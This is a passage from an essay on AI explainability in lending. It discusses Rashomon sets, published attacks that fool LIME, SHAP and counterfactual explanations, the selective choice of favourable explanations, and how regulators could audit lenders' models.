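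To justify holding Anna's time at her address against her, the lender would need evidence that time at an address predicts repayment among people like her. It would also help to know whether an equally accurate model could ignore this factor. Rudin's work on Rashomon sets suggests that such a model may well exist, and if it does, the lender can hardly claim to need the factor. Even a complete circuit diagram of the lender's network would not supply this evidence, because the evidence concerns borrowers and alternative models.

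The causal account still matters because people can't demand a justification for a factor if they don't know the model uses it. That is a good argument for keeping the American duty to give reasons, even though the duty doesn't require anyone to defend those reasons. But a regulator that received only lists of reasons would itself have to do most of the work of judging the model.

### Choosing a favourable explanation

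A researcher who explains a network usually wants the explanation to be right. A lender facing a complaint may prefer one that looks good. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how a dishonest company could exploit this. Both methods question a model about altered copies of a real case, and many of those copies look unlike any real person. A company can train a detector to recognise them and then use the combined model

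e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

where f is the model it wants to use and ψ is a harmless one that it wants people to see.

In one experiment, Slack and colleagues used data on German borrowers. The model f classified real borrowers by gender alone, while ψ used the size of the repayments relative to income. The explanations often attributed the decisions about real borrowers to the repayments. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

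Models can also be trained to produce misleading counterfactual explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues trained models for which the usual search methods found similarly demanding changes for two groups of people. When applied to slightly altered inputs, the same methods found much easier changes for the favoured group. An auditor who tested only the unaltered inputs would have concluded that the model treated both groups alike.

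These attacks require deliberate fraud, which a company might be reluctant to risk. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that a company often doesn't need to cheat. Different methods, or the same method with different settings, can give different explanations of one decision, and there is usually no agreed fact about which is correct, so the company can pick whichever suits it. Anna's lender could do this even with four factors and a readable formula, by choosing a comparison group that put either her income or her address at the top of the list.

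Bordt and colleagues add that a regulator would need access to the model and the data to detect a misleading explanation. With that access, it could test the model directly and would not need the company's explanation.

Their argument is strongest for feature attributions. A counterfactual is either true or false of a given model, so a single query can expose a false one. But a company can still choose which true counterfactual to give. Suppose another applicant, Ben, earns 205 points on Anna's four factors, but the lender deducts 25 because of his postcode. The lender could truthfully tell him, "We would have approved the loan if you had earned €20,000 more," and so conceal why it refused him. The American rules would forbid the lender to leave out the postcode if it was a principal reason, and the CJEU's judgment would require the lender to tell Ben which of his data it had used. Ben would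 have no way to know whether the lender had complied.

A regulator with full access to a model can still find explanations useful. DeGrave and colleagues had full access to their COVID-19 networks, and saliency maps still helped them decide which parts of the X-rays to alter. A regulator could use explanations in the same way, provided it chose the method and ran it itself. It could also fix the comparison group for applicants' notices in advance, so that lenders could no longer choose between Anna's two lists after seeing them.
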